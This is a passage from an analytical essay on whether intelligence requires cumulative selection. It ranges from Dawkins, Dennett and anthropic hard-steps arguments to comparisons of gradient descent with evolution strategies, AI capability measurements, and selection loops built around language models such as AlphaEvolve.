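Human-level intelligence easily meets this definition. One can write tests for it before looking at any candidate, and a random tangle of neurons would fail them. But how improbable something is depends on the starting point. Cells arranged at random are very unlikely to form an adult mind, but a healthy infant growing up among people is quite likely to develop one. The first premise therefore applies to intelligence built from scratch, and gives no reason to think a new intelligence improbable once a genome or an engineer exists.

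### The rivals to selection

Dawkins has put the second premise in a weaker and a stronger form. In *The replicators*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he calls Darwin's solution "the only feasible one so far suggested", which leaves room for a better one later. In his 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", which gave the idea its name, he claims that only Darwinian selection can, even in principle, explain adaptive complexity (quoted in Lewens, *Universal Darwinism*, 2021). According to Christian, in *Universal Darwinism and Human History*, the essay predicts that any life beyond Earth will also have evolved by Darwinian principles, though perhaps with something other than genes being copied.

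Dawkins argues for the stronger form in the last chapter of *The Blind Watchmaker* by examining the rival theories. One is Lamarckism, the theory that organisms pass on changes they acquire during life. Most of those changes are injuries and wear, so children would inherit broken legs and smallpox scars along with toughened feet. Something would have to separate the improvements from the damage, and Dawkins argues that only earlier selection could have supplied it. For example, friction wears most materials thin, but it thickens skin because ancestors whose skin responded this way left more offspring. Lamarckians also hold that use enlarges an organ and disuse shrinks it. This rule is too crude to build an eye, since light passing through a lens doesn't make the lens clearer. Another rival is random genetic drift, which may account for most changes in DNA but has no tendency towards improvement.

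Dawkins treats learning in the same way. Animals learn to avoid what hurts them, but their brains determine what hurts. Breeders might even be able to produce animals that enjoy injury and find nutritious food painful, by keeping them in padded cages under constant veterinary care. These animals would learn as readily as others, but they would learn to destroy themselves. They don't exist in nature because they would leave no descendants. On this account, learning improves an animal only because selection has already set what the animal learns to seek and avoid.

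In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett reaches a similar position by treating natural selection as an algorithm, a series of simple steps that work without anyone understanding them. He contrasts two kinds of explanation for design. A "crane" is a process that speeds up the building of design and is itself the product of simpler processes, such as sexual reproduction, which evolved. A "skyhook" would be a mind or power that creates design without having come from anything simpler. Dennett claims that there are only cranes. On this view, a human engineer is a very fast crane who can produce in a year what selection might never produce, but who is the product of a long history of selection.

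This is an argument by elimination, so its strength depends on whether its list of rivals is complete. Dawkins gives strong reasons why the known rivals fail, but these do not rule out one that nobody has thought of yet. Lewens accepts that adaptation has always required some interplay of variation and selection at some point in a system's history, but argues that populations that adapt by reproducing differ in important ways from systems that adapt by rearranging themselves, such as neural networks and cultural groups. Lewens concludes that universal Darwinism holds only if its key claims are read loosely.

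The argument also allows for some chance. Selection can't begin until something exists that copies itself, so *The Blind Watchmaker* has to assume one chance event at the start. Dawkins accepts some luck in an explanation, but it is hard to say how much to allow.

Calling Darwinism "universal" also doesn't mean that selection is at work wherever things compete. In a 2008 newspaper article quoted in the blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014), Dawkins cautions against applying a garbled version of natural selection to every subject. His first example is the idea that the "fittest" firms survive in the market.

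### Four meanings of "necessary"

Cumulative selection is not logically necessary for intelligence. A mind that assembled itself by accident would be absurdly improbable, but not contradictory. In *Without Miracles*, a book about selection in many fields, Cziko (1995) quotes a commentator who imagines a world where people gain knowledge by prayer. Whether our world is like that is a factual question that logic can't settle.

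The claim that intelligence needs cumulative selection could also mean that the first intelligence, which had no designer, needed it. This is the meaning Dawkins's argument supports, since both its premises are about processes that nobody directs. The support is strong but not conclusive, because the only known process may not be the only possible one.

A broader claim is that every intelligence has cumulative selection somewhere in its ancestry. This follows from the claim about the first intelligence, provided that the chain of designers doesn't go back forever. Dawkins agrees, and treats cars and computers as honorary biological objects because they get their complexity from living things. But a pocket calculator has the same ancestry, so the claim doesn't distinguish intelligence from other products of design.

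The strongest claim is that each new intelligence needs cumulative selection of its own. Anyone who expects AI to require a population of competing programs, or who looks to markets to supply the competition, must assume something like this. Dawkins's argument doesn't support it, because its premises don't cover what designers can do. A child's mind is a familiar counterexample, since it grows from a genome and some years of experience, with no generations of organisms being born and dying in between. A defender could reply that the genome came from selection, but that only repeats the claim that intelligence needs selection in its ancestry. The defender could instead reply that the child's learning is itself a kind of cumulative selection.

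### Is thinking a kind of selection?

The comparison between scientific thought and natural selection is nearly as old as Darwin's theory. JSW (2010), in *A conversation about scientific evolution*, credits Darwin's friend Thomas Henry Huxley with making it first. The philosopher Karl Popper wrote of a natural selection of hypotheses, in which our knowledge at any moment is whatever has survived testing so far. The advantage, in Popper's phrase, is that "our hypotheses die in our stead". For example, someone can imagine crossing a rotten bridge and reject the plan without risking a fall.

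The psychologist B. F. Skinner applied the comparison to behaviour. A rat in a cage does many things, and if pressing a lever brings food, the rat presses it more often. In a 1981 essay, Skinner called this "selection by consequences" and treated it, natural selection and the evolution of cultures as three cases of one principle.

Another psychologist, Donald Campbell, argued in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, where "blind" means that the thinker does not know in advance which attempt will succeed. Cziko quotes him as calling this process "fundamental to all inductive achievements, to all genuine increases in knowledge". If Campbell was right, a child goes through a great deal of selection while growing up, and each new intelligence needs some selection of its own.

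Some learning in the body works by blind variation and selection. The immune system makes many different antibodies and multiplies those that bind to an invader, which Cziko counts as empirical evidence for Campbell's theory. Ordinary thinking looks different, because people faced with a practical problem rarely try things at random. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a web essay, replies that people's expectations came from earlier trial and error and that they remember what succeeded, but it says it postulates this for every case. On that assumption, no example of well-guided thinking could count against the theory, because a defender can always attribute the guidance to an earlier search that nobody observed.

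The dispute was still unresolved after more than fifty years. Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, suggests that this may be because neither side had defined "creativity" or "blindness". Simonton describes each idea by how likely the thinker is to come up with it, how useful it is, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. Someone typing their own PIN into a cash machine is not blind at all, a thief with a stolen card and 10,000 possible PINs to choose from is completely blind, and most thinking falls somewhere between. But if blindness is a matter of degree, Campbell's claim may mean only that people who discover something didn't fully know it before, which is true by definition.

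Cziko considers whether the theory is a tautology and answers that Campbell's claim can be tested by looking for something that comes to fit its surroundings without selection. In one simple case, a locksmith pushes a blank key into a lock, sees where the lock marks it, and files the key at those places. The lock shapes the key directly, and nobody makes a range of keys to choose from. Copying a program onto a second computer also gives that computer new abilities without selection, though Cziko objects that copying only transmits a design somebody had already developed.

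The most important case is backpropagation, the calculation behind gradient descent in neural networks. It improves a single network directly, without generating rivals and discarding most of them. Cziko accepts it as an exception but notes that such a network, like an evolving species, can get stuck far from the best solution. Its trainers must then restart from new random settings, which is blind variation. Neural networks have advanced greatly since 1995, and trained AI systems are now the main test of whether selection is needed.

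Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process producing a good fit must now work by selection. Cziko still holds that any process that works in another way must owe its origin to selection.

Calling thought a kind of selection therefore doesn't show that each new intelligence needs its own selection process. Much learning isn't selection in the narrow sense, in which copies multiply at different rates over many generations. If selection instead means any trial whose result guides the next, nearly every method of learning qualifies, and the claim is no longer about populations. The wide meaning would also make it pointless to ask whether markets supply cumulative selection, because even a monopoly with one thoughtful employee would have plenty of it.

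### Evolution as evidence that AI is feasible

Some writers see the same history as encouraging for engineers. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared intelligence with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers's version of the argument is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long.

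Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments here. Both start from the premise that evolution produced human intelligence, and both add that this was therefore "non-hard" for evolution, meaning roughly that it didn't take extraordinary luck. They differ in the next step:

- The argument from problem difficulty holds that if evolution could do it without extraordinary luck, engineers will not find it extremely difficult, by whatever method they choose.
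- The argument from evolutionary algorithms holds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the amount of selection that produced us.

The argument from problem difficulty fits well with the view that only the first intelligence needed selection, but it conflicts with the view that each new intelligence needs it, unless engineers choose to use selection themselves. The argument is weakest in its step from evolution to engineers, which needs evidence about how good engineers are. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone with enough confidence in AI researchers wouldn't need the argument, because such researchers could solve even problems that were too hard for evolution.

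The argument from evolutionary algorithms would work even if every intelligence needed its own selection. But the search would require an infeasible amount of computation unless engineers can run it far more efficiently than nature did.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

Both arguments also depend on the premise that intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce, and our existence does not establish this. Shulman and Bostrom describe two possibilities. Under Non-hard Intelligence, small improvements lead smoothly from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually produce such brains. Under Hard Intelligence, no smooth path exists, and only one living planet in 10^1000 produces them. In either case, everyone who asks how hard it was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises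 because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

If Hard Intelligence is true, cumulative selection may have been necessary for the human mind but far from sufficient. Odds of one in 10^1000 that intelligence evolves would correspond to about 3,300 bits of luck, which is little more than 1% of even the lowest estimate of the information selection has added to our genome since the split from chimpanzees. The size of the genome therefore can't rule out luck on that scale. Under Hard Intelligence, a market or a population of programs could undergo as much selection as life on Earth did and still almost certainly produce nothing intelligent.

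People disagree about how to reason about such cases. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main approaches with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10, and if it lands tails, a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. On heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and on tails only 1% of people are. Learning that you are in one of those rooms therefore makes heads 100 times as likely as tails, a probability of 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates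 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two are equally likely.

The two approaches give very different results when applied to evolution. Under SSA, if the group is all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence for either hypothesis, because every member of the group would find that intelligence had evolved in its own past whichever one is true. Under SIA, our existence multiplies the odds in favor of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because that hypothesis implies 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us. A believer in SIA should therefore reject Hard Intelligence even if other evidence made it a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence.

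It is odd for such a strong conclusion about biology to depend so little on biological evidence. More strangely, SIA implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like themselves has to become certain of it. SIA also doesn't simply favour the easiest evolution possible, because if intelligence usually arose quickly, fewer observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years on their planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that believers in SIA can regard the premise as secure, while everyone else has to look at the evolutionary record.

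### Crows, octopuses and bird brains

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), evidence is useful when observers could have existed without finding it. Suppose echolocation occurs on either 1% or 100% of planets like ours, and both figures seem equally likely at first. People could have existed without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one. Any ability our ancestors needed must have evolved at least once for us to exist, but it didn't have to evolve twice. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages arrive at the same ability, is therefore evidence that the ability is not very hard to evolve.

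The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, tool use, and more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles have. The crow family separated from our lineage about 300 million years ago. A captive crow called Betty, with no training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

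Birds and mammals also seem to have evolved much of their sensory processing separately. In 2025 Rueda-Alaña and colleagues compared in *Science* how the circuits that process sensory information develop in chicks, geckos and mice. The circuits do comparable jobs, but their neurons form in different brain regions and at different stages of growth.

Shulman and Bostrom give several reasons for caution. A crow's cleverness may depend on methods that don't extend to human-level thought, just as a chess program's methods don't extend to other subjects. Intelligent animals also all inherited neurons, which evolved only once and may have required great luck. Eyes, similarly, evolved many times, but always with light-sensitive proteins and some control genes that the common ancestor already had. The planet may also have been unusually favourable, and every lineage on it would have shared that luck.

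Convergence is therefore evidence against a major barrier between primitive nervous systems and the brains of crows, but it is weak evidence about earlier or later steps. Only one lineage has built cities. That may mean the step from crow-like to human intelligence is hard, or only that the first species to take it keeps others from following. Humans have driven many species to extinction and are the dominant tool-users. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, add that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives. They point out that most of the abilities behind human technology, from tool use to passing on learned behaviour, exist in other species to a lesser degree.

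### Hard steps

The dates of evolutionary events provide another kind of evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that intelligent life took as long to appear on Earth as the Sun's whole lifetime, to within a factor of two. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligence typically evolved much faster than it did on Earth, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer, it almost never evolves before the star dies, and when it does, it probably appears late in the star's life. Carter therefore concluded that beings like us are rare, and that our origin depended on one or more "hard steps", each with an expected waiting time longer than the time available.

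The number of such steps affects how late success tends to come. If n hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all within a time t is proportional to t^n. Among planets that succeed within their habitable lifetime T, the share that succeeds by time t is

(t/T)^n

Carter assumed that Earth would be habitable for ten billion years, about half of which had passed. With three hard steps, only one in eight of the planets that evolve intelligence would do so as early as ours did, so Carter proposed one or two steps. More recent models give the biosphere only another one to two billion years. If 4.4 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years have passed, the share of such planets that would be as early as ours with seven steps is 0.8^7, or 21%, so even seven steps are plausible. Hundreds of steps are still implausible, because we would then expect to have evolved almost at the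 end of the habitable period.

The same model implies that little of the difficulty lies in recent human evolution. Given that the final step has only just happened, the earlier ones should be scattered at random through Earth's history. If there are seven steps in all, there is about a 0.8% chance that any of the other six falls within the six million years since our lineage split from chimpanzees'. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that this period probably contained at most one hard step.

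These calculations limit the number of hard steps but not how hard each one is. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with people who each have one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. If we hear only about the people who succeed, the hard locks all appear to take about the same time. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a lock that takes a million years to pick on average would seem to take 0.2 or 0.3 hours in those rare successes. A single step could therefore account for all the luck in Hard Intelligence.

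In a 2025 paper in *Science Advances*, Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with nuclei, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are about 0.84 billion years apart on average and fairly evenly spaced, as Carter's model predicts. But the main reason for thinking them improbable is that each seems to have happened only once, and Mills and colleagues give other explanations for that.

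An event can seem to have happened only once because the evidence of other occurrences has disappeared. The ancestors of plants acquired the ability to photosynthesise by taking in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know about them.

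Another explanation is that the first success prevents a second. Once oxygen-producing bacteria were widespread, a newcomer with a less efficient version of the same chemistry would have had little chance against them. The oxygen these bacteria released also destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

Mills and colleagues reject the assumption in Carter's timing argument that nothing could have delayed us. Animals and people couldn't have lived on the early Earth. They needed changes in the air and oceans that took billions of years, and living things caused many of those changes. On this view, intelligence came late because the planet was slow to become suitable for it, so the length of our evolutionary history would be a poor guide to how much selection intelligence requires.

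They claim to have a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it. Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes one test, which is to study the atmospheres of planets around other stars. If there are no hard steps, astronomers should find the full range of atmospheres that Earth has had, including today's. This would be good evidence about steps that change the air, such as the origin of photosynthesis. It would be much weaker evidence about the step from apes to people, which left hardly any trace in the atmosphere until the last few centuries.

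## Whether learning algorithms can replace selection

If gradient descent can produce human-level intelligence, a new mind doesn't need cumulative selection of its own. We can judge whether gradient descent can do this by looking at how it uses feedback and what systems trained this way can do.

### Who gets the credit

In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen imagines running a business where the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. The owner makes millions of decisions about premises, staff and advertising, and years later receives one bit of information about all of them. Working out which decisions caused the result is called the credit assignment problem.

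A model with three parameters can show how selection and gradient descent handle this problem. The model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds up the results. The inputs are 2, 1 and 0, and every parameter starts at 1, so the prediction is 3, but the right answer is 10.

Selection makes copies with small random changes and tests each one. If every copy raises or lowers each of the three parameters by 0.1, there are eight possible copies. The best two raise the first and second parameters and predict 3.3. One raises the third parameter and the other lowers it, which makes no difference because the third input is 0. Selection uses only the total score, so whichever copy it keeps includes a useless change.

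Gradient descent runs the model once, finds that the prediction is 7 too low, and works backwards through the arithmetic. A small increase in the first parameter raises the prediction by twice that increase, an increase in the second raises it by the same amount, and the third has no effect. Multiplying the error by each input gives 14, 7 and 0. Adding a tenth of these amounts changes the parameters to 2.4, 1.7 and 1, which raises the prediction to 6.5, halves the error and leaves the third parameter unchanged. Backpropagation extends this calculation to models with many layers, where one backward pass gives the direction in which to change each parameter, even if there are billions.

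Backpropagation needs an unbroken chain of calculation from the parameters to the error. Pretraining provides one, because the text contains the correct next word. A video game usually doesn't, because the network can't calculate how a slightly different move would have changed the final score. Policy-gradient methods avoid this problem by crediting actions according to the game's outcome. In an example by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Gwern quotes, a network plays 100 games of Pong with 200 decisions each, winning 12 and losing 88. The method makes all 2,400 decisions from the won games more likely and all 17,600 from the lost games less likely, using backpropagation to adjust the parameters behind each decision.

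Many of those decisions get the wrong label. If the network returns the ball well at frame 50 and misses it at frame 150, the good return counts as a mistake. Over thousands of games, good returns occur more often in wins than in losses, so the errors average out. Karpathy's network needed about 200,000 games to become slightly better than the game's built-in opponent.

Finer credit assignment can greatly reduce the amount of experience a learner needs. PILCO, a method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to trace the effect of each action, can learn to balance a pole in about 10 attempts, while policy gradients may need 10,000. But PILCO requires so much computation that it can't handle problems much harder than this one.

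### Evolution strategies

Some researchers train neural networks with a form of selection called evolution strategies. Each generation consists of copies of one network with random changes to the parameters. After testing the copies, the algorithm moves the original network towards the changes that went with high scores:

new θ = θ + α × (1/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

θ stands for the parameters, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, and zᵢ is that copy's score, rescaled so the scores average zero. N is the number of copies, and α sets the size of the step. Because the scores average zero, the sum divided by N is the covariance of score with change, which is the selection term of Price's equation, calculated for every parameter at once.

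In the three-parameter example, averaging over all eight copies gives changes in the ratio 2:1:0, the same direction that gradient descent found in one run. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) proves that this agreement is general. If the fitness function is smooth enough near the starting point, and the random changes shrink faster than 1/√d as the number of parameters d grows, the update converges to the gradient. Selection then estimates what backpropagation calculates directly. The two can differ when the changes are large, and selection also works where no gradient exists.

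The best-known early test, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017), compared evolution strategies with a policy-gradient method called A3C on Atari games. Evolution strategies matched A3C's final scores on most games but needed between 3 and 10 times as much data. They partly made up for this by skipping backpropagation, which cut computation to about a third. With roughly equal total computation, they did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

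Salimans and colleagues also explain when coarse feedback is an advantage. A policy-gradient estimate gets noisier as a game gets longer, because each action adds its own randomness. The noise in an evolution strategies estimate doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the method does relatively well when results come long after the decisions that caused them.

Few researchers expected evolution strategies to work on language models, which have billions of parameters to change at random. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) made the method work with only 30 randomly changed copies of the model per generation. They tested it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. A model with 3 billion parameters solved 10% of the puzzles before training, 32.5% after the best run of GRPO,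 a policy-gradient method that compares several answers to the same question, and 60.5% after evolution strategies. Evolution strategies also scored highest on the other six models.

That advantage may not be real. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared evolution strategies with GRPO on two small models and four sets of problems, and GRPO did better in seven of the eight comparisons. Both teams trained the same Llama model with 1 billion parameters on Countdown, and their results for evolution strategies were similar, at 16.8% and 15.2%. But GRPO reached at most 14.5% in the first study and 37.6% in the second. Much of the difference may therefore come from how well each team set up GRPO.

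Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged older skills. Accuracy on a test of common sense fell by about 10% from its peak, and the parameters moved about 1,000 times as far as under GRPO. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, reply that most of this movement has no effect and that older skills largely survive under suitable settings. They attribute the earlier result to overfitting on a small training set. In their experiments, GRPO improved a model's first answer more, while evolution strategies were better at raising the chance that at least one of 16 or 32 answers was right.

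These experiments all began with models pretrained by gradient descent, which seems to be why selection worked so well. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many better models lie close to a large pretrained model in parameter space. A single round of selection can find them by randomly changing copies of the model and keeping the best few, which then vote on each answer. This procedure was competitive with GRPO and evolution strategies. In small models, improvements are so rare that finding them takes a method such as gradient descent. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) mentions a related explanation, that fine-tuning a language model requires changes in only a few independent directions, however many parameters it has.

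Sarkar and colleagues went further and trained a small language model from random parameters by selection alone. Their method, EGGROLL, saves memory by building each random change from fewer random numbers. For a table of 1,000 by 1,000 parameters, it can use 2,000 instead of a million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives a formula by which this adds only about 0.4% to the variance of the estimate.

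With 1,048,576 copies per generation, the model trained by selection reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte of text, compared with 3.58 for a network of similar size trained by a basic form of gradient descent. The two networks had different designs, so the lower error doesn't show that selection learns better. Selection can therefore replace gradient descent in training a small language model, but here it took about 180 times as many hours of computing.

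### A slow loop around a fast one

Gwern argues that selection is still useful as a check on faster learners. A fast learner needs a goal, and that goal can be wrong. Evolution is slow and wasteful, but it weeds out animals that learn to seek the wrong things, because they leave no descendants. Over many generations, this outer loop produced brains with a much faster inner loop, which learns from pain and pleasure within seconds but can go wrong.

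In one of Gwern's examples, a Google DeepMind team trained 30 agents to play capture the flag in a video game. Within each match, the agents used gradient-based methods to learn from points awarded for things like taking a flag. Points are frequent, but an agent can collect many of them and still lose. The team therefore added an outer loop, which used match results to replace weak agents with altered copies of better ones. The alterations changed how much each agent valued different kinds of points. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been very slow, since each match yields at most one bit of information about all the decisions in it.

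Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested what an outer loop of selection adds to learning. They trained each network by gradient descent, bred from the networks that did best afterwards, and passed on their starting parameters rather than their learned ones. After 4,000 generations, a network learned to match items with their attributes in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for a network without this ancestry. The networks' error before learning had not fallen at all, so evolution had improved their ability to learn without supplying the knowledge. The journal, *eLife*, calls the evidence useful but incomplete. Saving about 1,450 passes is also tiny compared with the computation needed for 4,000 generations, so an outer loop like this is worthwhile only if very many learners inherit the result.

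Gwern's argument shows that a fast learner needs a check against reality, but the check doesn't have to be selection. A developer can test a model on problems it hasn't seen, find out why it fails and change its training. Gwern's case for selection is strongest where nobody can trace results back to their causes, as with a chief executive's decisions. However, Gwern doubts that companies evolve, because they can't copy themselves.

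### Who designs the learner

Even if the fast learner doesn't need selection once it exists, someone or something has to design it. Evolution did this in nature, and the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021) that people will do it for artificial general intelligence.

Byrnes compares the genome to the code that engineers write for training a model, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and an adult's thinking to the trained model. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution. They may still use automated searches to choose settings such as the number of layers, but Byrnes expects them to understand the learning algorithm and do most of the design themselves.

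One of Byrnes's reasons is that people who wanted to fly took ideas from birds but did not breed flying machines, and people also invented every well-known learning algorithm. Another is that automated search suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated to write by hand. A program that recognises trucks in photographs, for example, needs a great many details about what trucks look like and takes a fraction of a second to test. A learning algorithm can rest on a few simple principles, but testing it may take weeks of training on a supercomputer. If each test takes months, the search gets only dozens of bits of feedback in a reasonable time, which is enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent a new way of learning.

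Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by blind search would probably run slowly. For example, a neural network that needs a memory might have to imitate one with large numbers of multiplications, even though the computer it runs on has fast memory built in. A programmer who knew that the algorithm needed memory would use the built-in memory.

Byrnes acknowledges a weak point in this argument. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could use new information in its input without any change to its parameters, and gradient descent had produced that ability without anyone programming it. Byrnes did not expect such models to become generally intelligent by themselves, because people keep learning as they think, while a trained model's parameters stay fixed. That prediction looks weaker now that models with fixed parameters can complete tasks that take people many hours. But if Byrnes was wrong, gradient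 descent took over evolution's role as the designer without needing a population of competing programs.

### What trained systems can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, where a task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. This length was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It also reports that the length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software.

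*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the estimated lengths of the tasks models can complete could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These estimates also seem to overstate how well models do on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's method with AI companies' own data on real work. For the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

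Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

In mathematics, AI systems have gone beyond what people had managed. In November 2026 they helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems. They also contributed to formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contrasts such results with simple tasks that models still get wrong, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture of coffee mugs.

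Their exam has 544 questions in groups of four similar ones, built from questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, their average fell to 85.8%. Of all the wrong answers models gave, 73% involved visual perception.

It is not clear that people are more consistent. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, even though the exam includes only questions that at least three out of four people got right. Each person answered each question once, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. The exam does show that models make mistakes that would be unusual in people of similar ability, since few people who can do advanced mathematics have trouble counting mugs.

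These systems are close to human-level intelligence. They exceed nearly everyone in mathematics and much of programming, but trail people in some tasks that depend on judgement and in some kinds of visual perception. Gradient descent produced nearly all of the abilities they already have, which cover most of what people once considered out of reach for machines. Someone who holds that each new intelligence needs its own cumulative selection could still argue that closing the remaining gaps will require it.

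Developers select among models, but this adds little information. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs supplies about ten bits, so even a hundred such rounds would supply only about 1,000 bits. A more serious objection to the claim that learning algorithms can replace selection is that the models learned from text written by people, whose minds evolved.

### The case for open-ended search

Some researchers doubt that gradient descent on a fixed task will be enough. In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", which would automatically search for network designs, learning algorithms, and environments to learn in. This search would form the outer loop and could use gradient descent inside it. Like Moravec and Chalmers, Clune saw evolution as encouraging, and argued that a similar process might reach general intelligence sooner than building each part by hand.

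In a 2024 paper, Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that superhuman intelligence has to be open-ended. They define a system as open-ended if, to an observer, its output stays both novel and learnable. Output is novel if it keeps getting harder to predict from what the observer knew at any earlier time, and learnable if seeing more of the system's history makes it easier to predict. Random noise isn't open-ended because an observer can't learn to predict it. A model trained once on a fixed body of text isn't either, because its output eventually stops being novel. The definition doesn't mention selection, and Hughes and colleagues count evolutionary algorithms as only one of several ways to achieve open-endedness.

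Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, explain what evolution might add to learning algorithms. A search that always keeps the candidate closest to its goal can get stuck, because the steps that lead to a good solution may not look promising at first. Some evolutionary algorithms avoid this by sorting candidates into niches and having them compete only within their niche, so unusual candidates can survive long enough to lead to a good solution. Hamidi and Deacon see this approach as complementary to gradient descent, and expect directed search to be efficient when a solution is easy to check.

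They also discuss the possibility that selection happens inside the brain, where patterns of activity that solve a problem well would be copied to neighbouring circuits. If so, ordinary human learning would partly be cumulative selection. They describe the proposed mechanisms as hypothetical.

### Selection around a language model

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, applies selection to computer programs that a language model changes. The model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and a database keeps programs that are good or unusual. The model then receives some of the saved programs and proposes further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also improved the scheduling of work in Google's data centres, which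 recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Clune and colleagues presented the same month, is a coding program that rewrites its own code. It tests each new version on programming problems and archives those that still work, so that later versions can build on any of them. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside it never changed, so all the improvement came from better tools and procedures around the model.

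Both systems use cumulative selection, and their developers tested whether it mattered. AlphaEvolve did worse when the model kept revising the original program instead of building on earlier successes. The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse without its archive. But AlphaEvolve also did worse with a smaller language model, so the quality of the proposals matters too.

A later system suggests that progress comes more from the language model's proposals than from selection. In September 2025, Sakana AI introduced ShinkaEvolve, which found a record arrangement of 26 circles in a square after testing only 150 programs. Even if each test had supplied ten bits of information, a generous estimate, the total would have been 1,500 bits, or fewer than 200 characters of text. A working program for this problem is much longer than that, so nearly everything in it must have come from the language model, which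 had learned to write programs by gradient descent. Unlike Dawkins's weasel program, which relied on selection for all its progress, these systems start each round with an informed guess.

Selection in these systems also depends on a quick and reliable test. AlphaEvolve can count multiplications, and the Darwin Gödel Machine can check whether a program works. METR's staff had to judge for themselves whether a newly designed evaluation was useful, and a loop that waited for their judgment each round would complete far fewer rounds.

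## Whether firms and startups pass on their traits

Firms easily meet some of the conditions for cumulative selection. They differ from one another, they compete for customers and money, and many fail. Some also give rise to new firms, as when employees leave to start a rival company. It is doubtful whether firms meet the condition of inheritance, which requires new firms to resemble the ones they came from closely enough, and for enough generations, for improvements to accumulate.

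### The case against inheritance

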